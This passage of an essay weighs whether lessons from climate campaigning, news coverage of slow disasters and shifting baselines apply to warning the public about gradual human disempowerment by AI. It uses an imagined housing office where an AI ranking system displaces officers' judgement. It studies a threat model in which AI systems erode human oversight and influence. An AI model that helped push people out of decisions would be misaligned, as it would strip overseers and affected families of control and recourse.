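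One of Utz's remedies is to show users how much energy and water each request uses. Davies's argument suggests that this remedy is limited. A resident of West Des Moines who is worried about the water supply gains little when a user in Leeds sees that figure, unless seeing it leads to a change in what the company or the city does. Utz acknowledges the related criticism that movements for slower living shift responsibility for the environment onto individual consumers.

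Gradual disempowerment is dispersed and delayed, as slow violence is, but the term fits it less well. Absolute disempowerment, which leaves people unable to meet basic needs, would count as slow violence on almost any reading. It is harder to apply the term to relative disempowerment, which leaves people comfortable. Davies notes that the word "violence" implies brutality and intent, and warns that it loses its force when people stretch it to cover everything. Contented, well-paid people would probably stop listening to a campaigner who told them they were victims of violence.

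It is also hard to say who would be harming whom. In Nixon's cases, the people who profit from the oil are mostly not the people who live with the spill. In Ruth's imaginary housing office, the same family may both get a flat sooner and lose the chance to argue with someone who could change the decision.

Another of Nixon's ideas, "displacement without moving", fits better. It happens when people stay where they are but lose the land and resources that made the place liveable. Daisy still owns the land that her family bought in 1878, but she can no longer garden there as she used to. Likewise, Ruth could keep her job and a country could keep holding elections after both had lost most of their influence over decisions. This is only an analogy, since Nixon was writing about people who could no longer live off their land, but it can describe a loss even when nobody acted brutally and the victim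 is not unhappy.

### Who could bear witness, and who would have to act

If Davies is right, the best early witnesses to a loss of influence would be people who have watched one institution for a long time. Ruth's older colleagues would remember when officers argued over difficult cases. Families the system turned down would know how hard it had become to reach someone with the power to reconsider. AI researchers can explain what a system does, but few have worked in a housing office long enough to notice these changes.

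Managers could easily discount these witnesses by saying that the officers were protecting their jobs and the families were disappointed. Something similar happened in Britain with a much simpler computer system, the faulty accounting software Horizon. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on Horizon. Many had reported that the figures were wrong, and some were told that nobody else had the problem. Each was a credible witness to a fault in one branch, but they could not show a pattern until they found one another.

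In one respect, gradual disempowerment would be easier to draw attention to than pollution in Freetown, because it would also affect people whose testimony is taken seriously. Judges, doctors and members of parliament could notice that they were approving decisions they no longer understood, but they might have little reason to say so. The systems would save them time, and they could lose status by admitting that their approval had become a formality. Their testimony would be most persuasive while they were still benefiting from the systems, because it would then be hard to accuse them of resentment.

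Even believable witnesses need someone who is obliged to respond. Ruth's council could agree in advance to suspend the automated ranking if too few families were getting a proper review by a person, although deciding what to measure is a separate problem. The council would also have to accept that this trigger might cost it money just when the system seemed to be working well. An official who kept experienced staff as a precaution would face the same difficulty as the donor who acts on a famine warning, because if the precaution worked, the spending would seem unnecessary.

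A late response might also achieve less than it did in Somalia. Donors there neglected the warnings for eleven months but could still save many lives by doubling their funding in the twelfth. A council that had let its last experienced housing officers go could not replace their judgement in a month. If people's leverage over their institutions shrinks in the same way, a trigger has to take effect while they still have the means to act on it.

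## The dispute over whether climate is a good model for AI

Climate campaigners have spent decades finding out which messages and institutions work. Some writers want people who warn about AI to learn from them, while others think the two problems are so different that the lessons could mislead. AI may differ from climate change in several ways, including whether people would have enough time to act.

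### The case for learning from climate campaigners

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from about spring 2023, recommends patience. Scientists began to see global warming as a potentially serious problem in the 1950s, when hardly any of today's remedies were practical. Even in 1975, solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they did when the essay appeared. Governments held the first World Climate Conference in 1979 and adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015.

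The essay concludes that campaigners should not expect to solve AI risk quickly, and should found organisations, build relationships with politicians, officials and journalists, and get the public used to the idea that AI needs regulation. Its main evidence is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Many of the law's well-drafted details came from groups that had worked on climate policy for years, had earned politicians' trust, and had proposals ready when Congress was willing to act. But Congress cut back many of the law's clean-energy tax credits in 2025, less than three years after passing it.

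*Notes from the other existential risk*, written in summer 2026, draws on the climate movement's mistakes. Its author has spent most of a career getting people and businesses to care about climate change. One mistake was letting people treat 1.5 °C of warming as a cliff edge, so when 2024 became the first full year above that level, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost.

Another mistake was to treat adaptation, such as preparing cities for heatwaves, as surrender. Al Gore wrote in 1992 that believing people could adapt to almost anything was "a kind of laziness". He had changed his mind by 2008, but adaptation remained underfunded. The campaigner worries that people working on AI safety will also neglect measures that help society cope with AI, and cites researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that controlling which systems get built becomes harder as more developers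 can build them.

The campaigner also thinks the climate movement relied too much on facts and fear. It gained strength when school pupils, activists against fossil fuel investments and a group of elderly Swiss women who went to court made the climate their own cause. The campaigner believes AI governance already has plenty of policy proposals but no movement that broad.

Both essays advise against messages of doom, although such messages did well on some measures in the experiments by Malecki and colleagues and by Vlasceanu and colleagues.

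Lock-in is a better reason to copy climate campaigners. It happens when an early choice becomes hard to reverse because people have spent money on it and built routines around it. Jedlička, who otherwise criticises the idea of gradual disempowerment, gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. He adds that people may recognise a technology's long-term harms only once they depend on it, as they did with fossil fuels. Ruth's council could lock itself in by letting its experienced housing officers go.

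The response to ozone depletion is the most encouraging precedent for acting before a harm is complete. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals responsible. But the damage had already been observed when governments agreed to act, so this precedent is less useful to people who want action before any harm is visible.

*Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that AI may be easier to govern than the climate, because only a handful of companies and one or two dozen states matter, compared with billions of emitters. That is true of building advanced models, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence through the choices of countless employers, agencies and customers who use those models. In this respect, gradual disempowerment resembles climate change more than an AI takeover does, so the climate comparison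 may fit it better than it fits AI risk in general.

### AI moves faster than the climate

The best evidence of how fast AI is advancing comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal data at the AI company Anthropic and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before.

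Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working for the rate of AI progress to double. Suppose bigger computers and better algorithms each add one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units a year to four while computers still add one, algorithms must add three. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives the two equal weight, so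 with the same computing power, output rises with the square root of labour, and tripling output takes nine times as much labour.

Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten because each discovery makes the next one harder, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The equal weights are an assumption, and other weights would give a different answer.

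The public cannot easily see that AI progress is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. The faster trend becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Ordinary workplaces are changing much more slowly. According to Gallup's survey page *Artificial Intelligence*, 16% of US employees used AI at work daily in August 2026, and 32% used it at least a few times a week. A year earlier, the figures were 10% and 23%, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. If the share using AI at least a few times a week keeps growing by nine percentage points a year, it will reach half of employees in 2028.

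Even frequent AI users have seen only some of their work change. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that they spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. In May 2026, only 14% of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

For gradual disempowerment, the spread of AI through institutions matters more than the speed of research, because nobody loses influence to a more capable model until somebody uses it. But surveys of employees can miss important changes. A council could sign one contract that hands the ranking of every applicant to an AI system, even if most of its staff never opened a chatbot.

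AI's pace therefore mostly changes when the lessons from climate need to be applied. Organisations would need to build trust and draft proposals sooner, and councils would need to review their pre-agreed triggers more often. If a council planned to review its trigger every four years and the pace of AI progress then doubled, the technical change it expected over four years would arrive in two.

Public opinion may be harder to change quickly. According to the 2023 essay, people reject ideas as outlandish when campaigners push too far too fast. If so, a campaign for a wholly new idea would have to move slowly and could finish too late. Campaigners could save time by starting from something most people already accept, such as the right to appeal to a human official.

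### People may interpret the change and resist it

Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh, describe many processes that make the danger worse but hardly any that would slow it. In their accounts, societies move towards catastrophe with little opposition. But people act on how they interpret events, even when they are wrong. Customers who believe a sound bank is about to fail may all withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, workers who blame AI for job cuts may organise against it even if bad management was the true cause.

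People have often resisted new machines. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that the workers now under threat include highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI. It could come before any major technical breakthrough, because people respond to what they expect. It could take different forms in different places. For example, the European Union's worker protections might soften the shock of lost jobs, while the Chinese state might control both the technology and what people hear about it.

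Kulveit and colleagues have a strong reply in *Position*, the conference version of their paper, where they argue that replacing human labour weakens the means by which people could resist, such as voting and consumer choice. The same applies to strikes. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts, and a studio that could get good scripts from AI would have much less reason to settle. Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out.

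Some people may defend AI systems. Jedlička expects those whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and people may also grow fond of AI. He cites a study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak.

This objection concerns whether gradual disempowerment will happen more than how to communicate it. For communicators, it mainly affects timing, because people can resist most effectively while institutions still need them. It also creates a credibility problem, because a warning that provokes enough resistance will make its own forecast wrong. Climate scientists face a similar problem, and publish separate projections for different levels of future emissions. People who warn about AI could likewise describe what would happen if councils kept their experienced officers and if they let them go.

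### Losing influence may feel like a benefit

*Notes from the other existential risk* says that "nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer." AI's benefits are large and its developers pursue them, which makes restraint harder to argue for. But this exaggerates the difference, because fossil fuels heated homes, powered hospitals and made travel cheap, and people chose them willingly.

The important difference between climate and AI is whether the safer substitute can compete commercially. An electric car gives its driver the same journey without the exhaust, and clean energy is now often cheaper than fossil fuels. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* expresses doubt that safe AI will ever have the same commercial advantage over unsafe AI. Gradual disempowerment poses a further difficulty because the benefit and the loss may be the same thing, as when Ruth works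 shorter hours because she no longer reads the cases.

In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations with AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity and efficiency. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that users notice gains in speed and creativity, but are also more likely to have had good jobs already.

The best reply to the objection is that these gains are unevenly spread. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults, found that 55% of workers do not use AI regularly. The 9% who say it saves them eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved. Most workers would therefore give up little if their employer kept people in charge of important decisions. But the savings rise with education, income and seniority, so the people with the most say over how an organisation uses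 AI often gain the most from it.

Because of these benefits, one lesson from climate campaigns does not apply to AI, at least for contented users. Campaigners cannot rely on showing these users that they are already being hurt, as they can with people whose street has flooded. A message to Ruth would do better to accept that the system saves her time and ask which decisions she would still want a person to make.

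### Experts disagree about the forecast

Climate warnings rest on physics and measurement. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and thermometers have since recorded the warming. Gradual disempowerment is a forecast about institutions, and nobody has a comparable way to measure it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would dispute the forecast. They argue that AI is a "normal technology", meaning that it may be as important as electricity but will spread about as slowly, because people need time to reorganise their work around it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to take decades.

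In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that a technology's social effects are hard to predict from the technology alone. The popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did some harms from chatbots that flatter their users, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised when they wrote in 2025. This unpredictability is a good reason to distrust detailed accounts of how people will lose influence, but also confident forecasts that change will take decades.

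*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the normal-technology view is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if that is so, it does not show that the view is wrong. More usefully, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* reads Narayanan's comments as allowing for steady progress over a few decades towards systems that could substitute for people in much of what they do. If that reading is right, proponents of the normal-technology view disagree with proponents of gradual disempowerment less about the technology than about what people will do once they have it.

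Narayanan and Kapoor expect that more and more human work will consist of directing and supervising AI, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push the supervisors aside. Both accounts would fit the first few years in Ruth's office, when the system ranks the families and she corrects it, but they differ over whether she will still be correcting it in the tenth year.

The two views also lead to different policies. In a presentation, Narayanan advises governments to "improve resilience, promote diffusion". People worried about disempowerment could support improving resilience, but promoting diffusion could speed up the very thing they fear, the replacement of people by AI.

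Because of this disagreement, advocates cannot copy the climate movement's message that 97% of scientists agree. No such consensus exists on gradual disempowerment, and opponents could easily refute anyone who claimed one. Doing without a consensus message may matter little, because *Notes from the other existential risk* includes the 97% figure among the messages that failed to connect climate change to people's daily lives.

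The same essay recommends preparations that would make sense whichever forecast is right. A right of appeal to a human official, for example, would help catch ordinary errors if Narayanan and Kapoor are correct, and would also preserve some human influence if Kulveit and colleagues are.

### The comparison may bring climate politics with it

In the United States, Democrats worry much more about climate change than Republicans do. Saying that AI is "like climate change" might therefore persuade some people on the left that the problem is serious, but lead some on the right to dismiss it as a left-wing cause. An experiment could test this by giving people the same warning with or without the comparison and measuring how each party's supporters respond.

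Climate campaigning has also left some people tired of predictions. A reader who commented on *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* complained that each generation hears that the world will burn within 15 years, then reaches its thirties and finds that little has changed. The reader is hostile to climate activism in general, and one of the examples, the claim that the world had 12 years left, comes from a more careful statement. In 2018, the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require emissions to fall by almost half by 2030. It did not predict that disaster would begin that year. But the confusion supports the reader's broader point, because a policy deadline came to be understood as a prediction of when disaster would strike.

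The same could happen to AI forecasts. According to the subtitle of Cotra's article, a "naive extrapolation" of the current acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. A campaigner who repeated the date without the word "naive" might have to explain in November 2027 why superintelligence had not arrived. Gradual disempowerment does not depend on superintelligence arriving by any particular date, so campaigners have little reason to take that risk.

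To counter discouragement, the essay recommends seeking early victories, even small ones, so that supporters can see progress. It also recommends a "big tent", in which people worried about deepfakes and people worried about extinction treat one another as allies. A broad coalition might keep AI from becoming one party's issue, but the climate comparison could still divide people.

The partisanship around climate is a reason only to avoid making the comparison in public. A campaigner can still avoid false thresholds, build trusted organisations and prepare proposals early without mentioning the climate. In Britain, the Horizon scandal would be a more useful comparison for many audiences, because officials believed a computer system over the people who used it.

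## Do people fail to notice gradual change?

The residents Davies interviewed in Freetown had noticed the slow damage around them, but not everyone does. Some people may get used to gradual change where they live, and others may never hear about it because they live far away and news editors don't cover it.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, the largest study of how people get used to change, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million people posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They searched for tweets about the weather using a list of words, and checked the method by reading 6,000 tweets themselves.

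The researchers judged how unusual a temperature was by comparing it with the county's 1981–1990 average for that week of the year. By the 2010s, some counties had warmed a lot in some seasons, while others had hardly changed or had cooled, so the researchers could compare places with equally unusual temperatures but different recent histories. They also allowed for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

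People tweeted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but only while it was new. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C colder than in the 1980s prompted extra tweets at first, but none once a county had experienced such weather for more than five years in a row. Extra tweets about hot, humid weather seemed to fade even faster, though that estimate is less precise, and the pattern is much less clear when the analysis includes drier places. Moore and colleagues inferred from the cold-weather results that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, and that the weather two to four years earlier counts most.

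People may have adapted, for example by buying warmer coats or air conditioners, so that the weather bothered them less. Or they may have come to expect the weather but suffered from it just as much. To find out which, the researchers scored the positive and negative language in tweets that did not mention the weather. If people had adapted, their mood should have recovered. But extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on the temperature.

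This is good evidence that people came to see the weather as normal without adapting to it, but the language of tweets is a rough measure of harm. Air conditioning, for example, could save lives in a heatwave without improving the mood of people's tweets.

Moore and colleagues then applied their moving baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate up to 2100 under RCP 8.5, a scenario with very high emissions. The country becomes much hotter than its 1981–2010 average. But a typical year is only slightly warmer than people expect, as measured by the moving baseline, and about 26% of years are cooler.

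Suppose a town warms by 0.05 °C a year, and its residents compare each year with the average from two to eight years earlier. The middle of that period is five years back, so a typical year feels 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 °C warmer than normal. After eighty years the town is 4 °C hotter, but a typical year still feels only 0.25 °C warmer than normal. If individual years also vary randomly around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, about 32% of them will feel cooler than normal. In this model, what people notice depends on how fast the climate is changing and hardly at all on how much it has already changed.

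However, a tweet shows only that somebody found the weather worth mentioning, not what they believe about the climate. The polls that van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed suggest that most people accept that the climate is changing. In a preliminary check, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was related to how warm a county had been compared with its moving baseline, but they say the link needs more work. They studied only average temperatures, and acknowledge that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires.

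### Shifting baselines and the boiling frog

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a slower version of this problem in 1995 and called it shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal, and so underestimates the long decline that came before. Liu and colleagues hoped their lake chart might counteract this tendency.

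Later studies of professional fishers fit Pauly's argument. In *Fishers’ knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea*, novices named an average of 2.5 depleted commercial species, while veterans named 5.4. Among the novices, 46% said that no seabed species had declined, but every veteran could name at least one that had. Experience explained only about 17% of the variation in the answers, so people who had fished for equally long often gave very different answers.

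Soga and Gaston reviewed 73 studies in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2024). On 55 of the 64 measures they could classify, older or more experienced people perceived more change, or remembered a healthier environment, than younger ones. The pattern was clearest for fish and other natural resources (22 of 23 measures) and weaker for climate change (24 of 31).

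The review counts how many results point each way, but not how large the differences are. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was, though Soga and Gaston doubt this explains much, because almost all the studies took place where the environment really had deteriorated. More seriously, every study compared people of different ages at a single time, and none followed the same people to see whether their idea of normal changed.

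People's baseline for what is normal can shift in two ways. In generational amnesia, older people remember the change but do not pass the memory on. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the change come to believe that things were always this way.

*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) looked for both in a new district of Harbin, China, checking people's answers against official records. The number of fish species in the local river had fallen from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then recovered to 64 by 2020. Most of the 1,018 people surveyed correctly judged how the river and the area's green space had changed. But some who had known the place before the recovery said it had simply improved, which the researchers count as personal amnesia.

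People who had known the area longer knew more about it, but age did not predict knowledge. A sixty-year-old newcomer may therefore know less about a river's past than a thirty-year-old local. People who got their information from television, which is state-run there, knew less about what the area used to be like.

Moore and colleagues call their result a "boiling frog" effect, after the story that a frog will sit in slowly heated water until it dies. The story is false. Baird (2012) explains in *Why can you boil a frog without it jumping out to safety* that a frog tries to escape once the water becomes uncomfortably hot, however slowly it warms. Today I Found Out's *Will a Frog Actually Allow Itself to be Boiled Alive* says that some nineteenth-century scientists reported that healthy frogs stayed put. But when the physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated a healthy frog, it grew uneasy at 25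 °C and struggled to get out until it died at 42 °C.

The story also describes the people in Moore's study imperfectly, because its frog never feels that anything is wrong. The Americans in the study still felt worse in extreme weather after they had stopped talking about it.

### What makes a disaster newsworthy

People living through a drought notice it, but people abroad depend largely on the news to learn of it. Editors strongly prefer covering some disasters over others.

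Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), checked which of about 5,000 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002 appeared on the American television networks' evening news. They then estimated how many people each type of disaster would have to kill, all else equal, to be as likely to get coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one person.

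| Type of disaster | Share covered | Deaths needed to match one volcano death |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The last figure is famous, but writers often cite it for the wrong type of disaster. Even the paper's introduction says that 40,000 people must die in a drought, but its table gives about that number for food shortages and a much lower one for droughts.

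The "tens of thousands" figure is also only a guess at the size of the difference, although the ranking is believable. In the researchers' model, a volcano is 64 percentage points more likely to make the news than an equally deadly food shortage, and each increase of one in the natural logarithm of deaths adds about 6.05 points. A food shortage would therefore need e^(64/6.05), or about 39,000, times as many deaths to close the gap. Changing the gap by 10 points, the standard error of the food-shortage estimate, would make this factor about five times larger or smaller. The data also included only 38 food shortages, of which about one reached the evening news.

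Eisensee and Strömberg also tested whether coverage changes what governments do. Worse disasters attract both more coverage and more aid, so comparing disasters that made the news with those that did not would not isolate the effect of coverage. Instead, they used the Olympic Games, which fill the news but have no effect on how badly a flood in another country hurts people. If disasters during the Games get less aid, lost coverage is the likely reason.

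They found that a disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and about 6 points less likely to receive American relief. It needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as a disaster on an ordinary day. Other big stories had a similar effect. In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks ignored the storm and its victims received no American government relief, although a storm of similar size the year before had received both coverage and aid.

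The result held when the researchers left out the most political Olympics to allow for the possibility that politicians were watching the Games themselves. They estimate that coverage raises the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points for disasters that make the news only on a quiet day. The average effect across all disasters is probably no more than 16 points, because many would receive aid, or go without it, regardless of coverage.

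Newer research suggests that the preference for sudden disasters extends beyond the United States and beyond television. In August 2026, the economists Thiemo Fetzer and Prashant Garg published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that covered 135 million articles from 466 news outlets in 123 countries. The University of Warwick's *Research finds that global media distorts coverage of climate disasters* (2026) reports that foreign outlets published 7.4% more articles about a country after an earthquake there, but did not systematically publish more after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. Coverage rose sharply once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people.

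Social ties also affected coverage. According to the University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026), German media would give a storm that killed 62 people in Mexico about as much attention as one that killed 100 in Bangladesh, which is closer to Germany. Bonn says the study covered just over 2,600 disasters, while Warwick says 3,769. Warwick's number matches an earlier version of the paper, so Warwick's other figures may also come from that version.

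The method may exaggerate the neglect of slow disasters. The earlier version of *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) measured the rise in coverage during the three days after a disaster began. A drought has no obvious first day, and newspapers might cover it lightly for a year without any three-day jump. Eisensee and Strömberg allowed about six weeks, which is fairer but still short for a famine. The low coverage of floods is harder to explain this way because floods begin suddenly. It suggests that editors look for dramatic pictures and many deaths as well as a sudden start.

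Our World in Data's *How many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy* points out that slow disasters leave the most time for prevention, but that their slowness keeps them out of the news while prevention is still possible.

### Would people forget how work was done before AI?

Moore's results do not show that people forget the past. A person can remember the snow of their childhood and still stop finding mild winters strange. Most people over forty remember life before smartphones but seldom remark that everyone now carries one. If AI took over more decisions, people might remember that officials used to make them, yet stop expecting officials to do so.

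How strange the change felt would depend on its speed. Suppose the share of cases that officers really decide in Ruth's imaginary housing office falls steadily from 100% to zero. Suppose also that people judge the office by what it was like between two and eight years earlier, as Americans seem to judge the weather. If the change takes fifty years, the share is never more than 10 percentage points below what people consider normal. If it takes five years, the share ends about 83 points below normal, and anyone who deals with the office regularly could hardly miss the change.

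Whether people lost influence quickly or slowly, an office in which they decided nothing would seem entirely normal eight years after the change was complete. A fast loss would therefore be easier to notice than a slow one, but only for a few years. These numbers are only an illustration, since a baseline for American weather may be a poor guide to how long people take to get used to changes at work.

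Offices also lose knowledge of the past when staff leave. If 15% of Ruth's colleagues left every year, only about 20% of the original staff would remain after ten years. Pauly was worried about generations of scientists with long careers, but a housing office could go through the same process within a decade. Families who apply for flats would have even less to compare with, because many apply only once. A family that the system turned down in the tenth year might assume that nobody had ever been able to argue with a decision. The Harbin survey supports this concern, because what people knew about the past depended on how long they had been there.

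Normalisation would be harder to tell from adaptation in Ruth's office than it was with the weather. Moore and colleagues could treat lasting bad moods as a sign that the harm continued. But Ruth's mood might improve as her hours got shorter, and a researcher who measured only her mood would conclude that she had adapted well, even if families could no longer get a decision changed.

Surveys of AI at work don't settle whether people notice gradual change. Most people who use AI frequently tell Gallup that they notice no change in collaboration or mental effort, but this could mean either that little has changed or that they have already got used to the change. Whether AI users can tell when it has influenced them is a separate question.

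A better study would start now, while many people still do their jobs without AI. Researchers could ask the same employees every year who makes particular decisions, who used to make them, and who ought to. They could then check the answers about the past against the office's records, as Gao and colleagues did with the river. If people's memories stayed accurate but their view of who ought to decide changed, they would have normalised the loss without forgetting it. If their memories also became inaccurate, that would be personal amnesia.

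News coverage would probably not make up for what people fail to notice. A story about Ruth's office would have no deaths, no dramatic pictures and no obvious day to run it. It would have one advantage over a story about a distant famine, because journalists live in the societies concerned and may see the same changes in their own work.

Eisensee and Strömberg suggest that news may influence domestic policy less than foreign policy, because people know more about conditions at home from their own experience. People would learn less from experience about a gradual loss of influence to AI, because their sense of what is normal would change as it happened.

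## Does a slow harm need an event before people believe it?

People who are used to a slow change may need a shock before they look at it again. Political scientists call such a shock a focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. John Kingdon, who coined the term in 1984, observed that governments often don't respond to statistics about a worsening problem until a crisis prompts them to.

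### When a disaster changes policy

Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), used earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to make Kingdon's idea precise enough to test. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or community, or reveals that such harm could come. The public and policymakers also learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland called these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which will have much effect.

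Many disasters have little political effect. *During Disaster* (2021), by DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues, explains that most disasters bring a burst of bad publicity, but the political agenda changes only when officials start looking for ways to fix the failures that the disaster exposed. Officials find this easier if the event seemed unforeseeable, because they can then blame chance, or if the damage is severe or widespread. Their response also depends heavily on how people explain what went wrong, since the explanation narrows the choice of remedies, and on whether one agency or many are responsible. A single disaster is often not enough to change policy, which tends to change after several similar ones.

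The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States get at least as much attention but rarely produce new laws, partly because each side repeatedly promotes its own account of the problem.

Gradual disempowerment would fit most of these conditions poorly. It would be spread across many agencies, and officials could hardly call it unforeseeable after researchers had published warnings.

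DeLeo and colleagues used COVID-19 to examine how far the theory applies to slower crises. The pandemic was harmful and rare, but it was global, it took weeks to reach the United States, and American officials knew about it before the public did. It still dominated politics. In their statistical model, a one-standard-deviation increase in cases was associated with almost 70% more entries in the *Congressional Record* and over 300% more stories in *The New York Times*, though they had only nine months of pandemic data. Congress passed eleven related laws between March and the autumn of 2020. Almost all dealt with the immediate damage and did little to prevent another pandemic.

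Researchers have concluded that statistics can affect people as strongly as an event does if they worsen quickly enough. People also seemed to pay more attention to milestones, such as 100,000 deaths, than to the daily count. The famine declaration in Somalia had a similar effect on donors.

Bird flu shows that governments sometimes prepare for a slow threat without waiting for a disaster. The H5N1 strain infected small numbers of people over several years and never became a pandemic, but it led American policymakers to revisit how they organised for health emergencies and who would be liable for harm from vaccines. It helped that they already knew what a flu pandemic was, because people judging the risk of AI disempowerment have no remembered example of a society losing its influence to machines.

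### How scientists tie a heatwave to a trend

Climate scientists can use disasters already in the news. Through extreme-event attribution, they estimate how much climate change altered the likelihood of a particular heatwave, flood or storm.

Philip and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast of the US and Canada in June 2021*, first had to define the event, and chose the highest daily temperature in an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. They fitted a statistical curve to past temperature records, allowing it to shift as the world warmed, and estimated that such heat occurs roughly once in 1,000 years in today's climate. They then repeated the calculation for the climate of the late nineteenth century, which was about 1.2 °C cooler, and made the same comparison in climate models.

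The final step is to divide the chance of the event in today's climate, p₁, by its chance in the cooler one, p₀. Philip and colleagues put this probability ratio at 150 or more. Since p₁ is about 1 in 1,000, p₀ is at most 1 in 150,000, which means the heatwave would have been virtually impossible without climate change.

The ratio is approximate, because the temperatures were so far above earlier records that "once in 1,000 years" is only a rough estimate. The heat also required an unusual weather pattern, so warming was not the only cause. But the ratio lets journalists describe warming's effect on this heatwave instead of on global averages, and the team released its first results about a week after the heat peaked, while people were still talking about it.

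Attributing an extreme weather event to climate change resembles the inquest into Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah's death in London, which linked air pollution, a harm known from national statistics, to one child. Both began after something terrible had happened.

### Does extreme weather change people's minds?

Cologna, Meiler and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries for *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (2025), the largest study of the question. They asked how much climate change had worsened six kinds of extreme weather in each person's own country, and the average answer was 3.8 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). People also rated their support for five climate policies. The share who "very much" supported a policy ranged from 22% for higher taxes on foods such as beef to 82% for protecting forests and land.

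In one study, people who blamed climate change for extreme weather were more likely to support climate policies. Living in a country with more extreme weather made much less difference. The researchers estimated the share of each country's population exposed to seven types of extreme weather event over the past few decades. Exposure to five of these did not predict support. Support was higher in countries with more exposure to wildfires and lower in those with more exposure to heavy rain, but both relationships disappeared in further checks.

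This suggests that a flood does little to increase support for climate policy unless people connect it to climate change. However, the survey shows only a correlation, and Cologna and colleagues acknowledge that people who already support climate policy may be quicker to blame climate change for a flood. They also measured people's beliefs about the weather, but not whether anyone had read an attribution study. Researchers could test whether such studies persuade people by randomly assigning them to see either a probability ratio or an ordinary weather report after a heatwave.

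The weak results for exposure don't rule out an effect either. The survey data don't show whether a given person had been in a flood, and a national average over decades cannot show the effect of a recent storm. Almost everyone in the sample lived somewhere that had had heatwaves, so there were few people without that exposure to compare them with.

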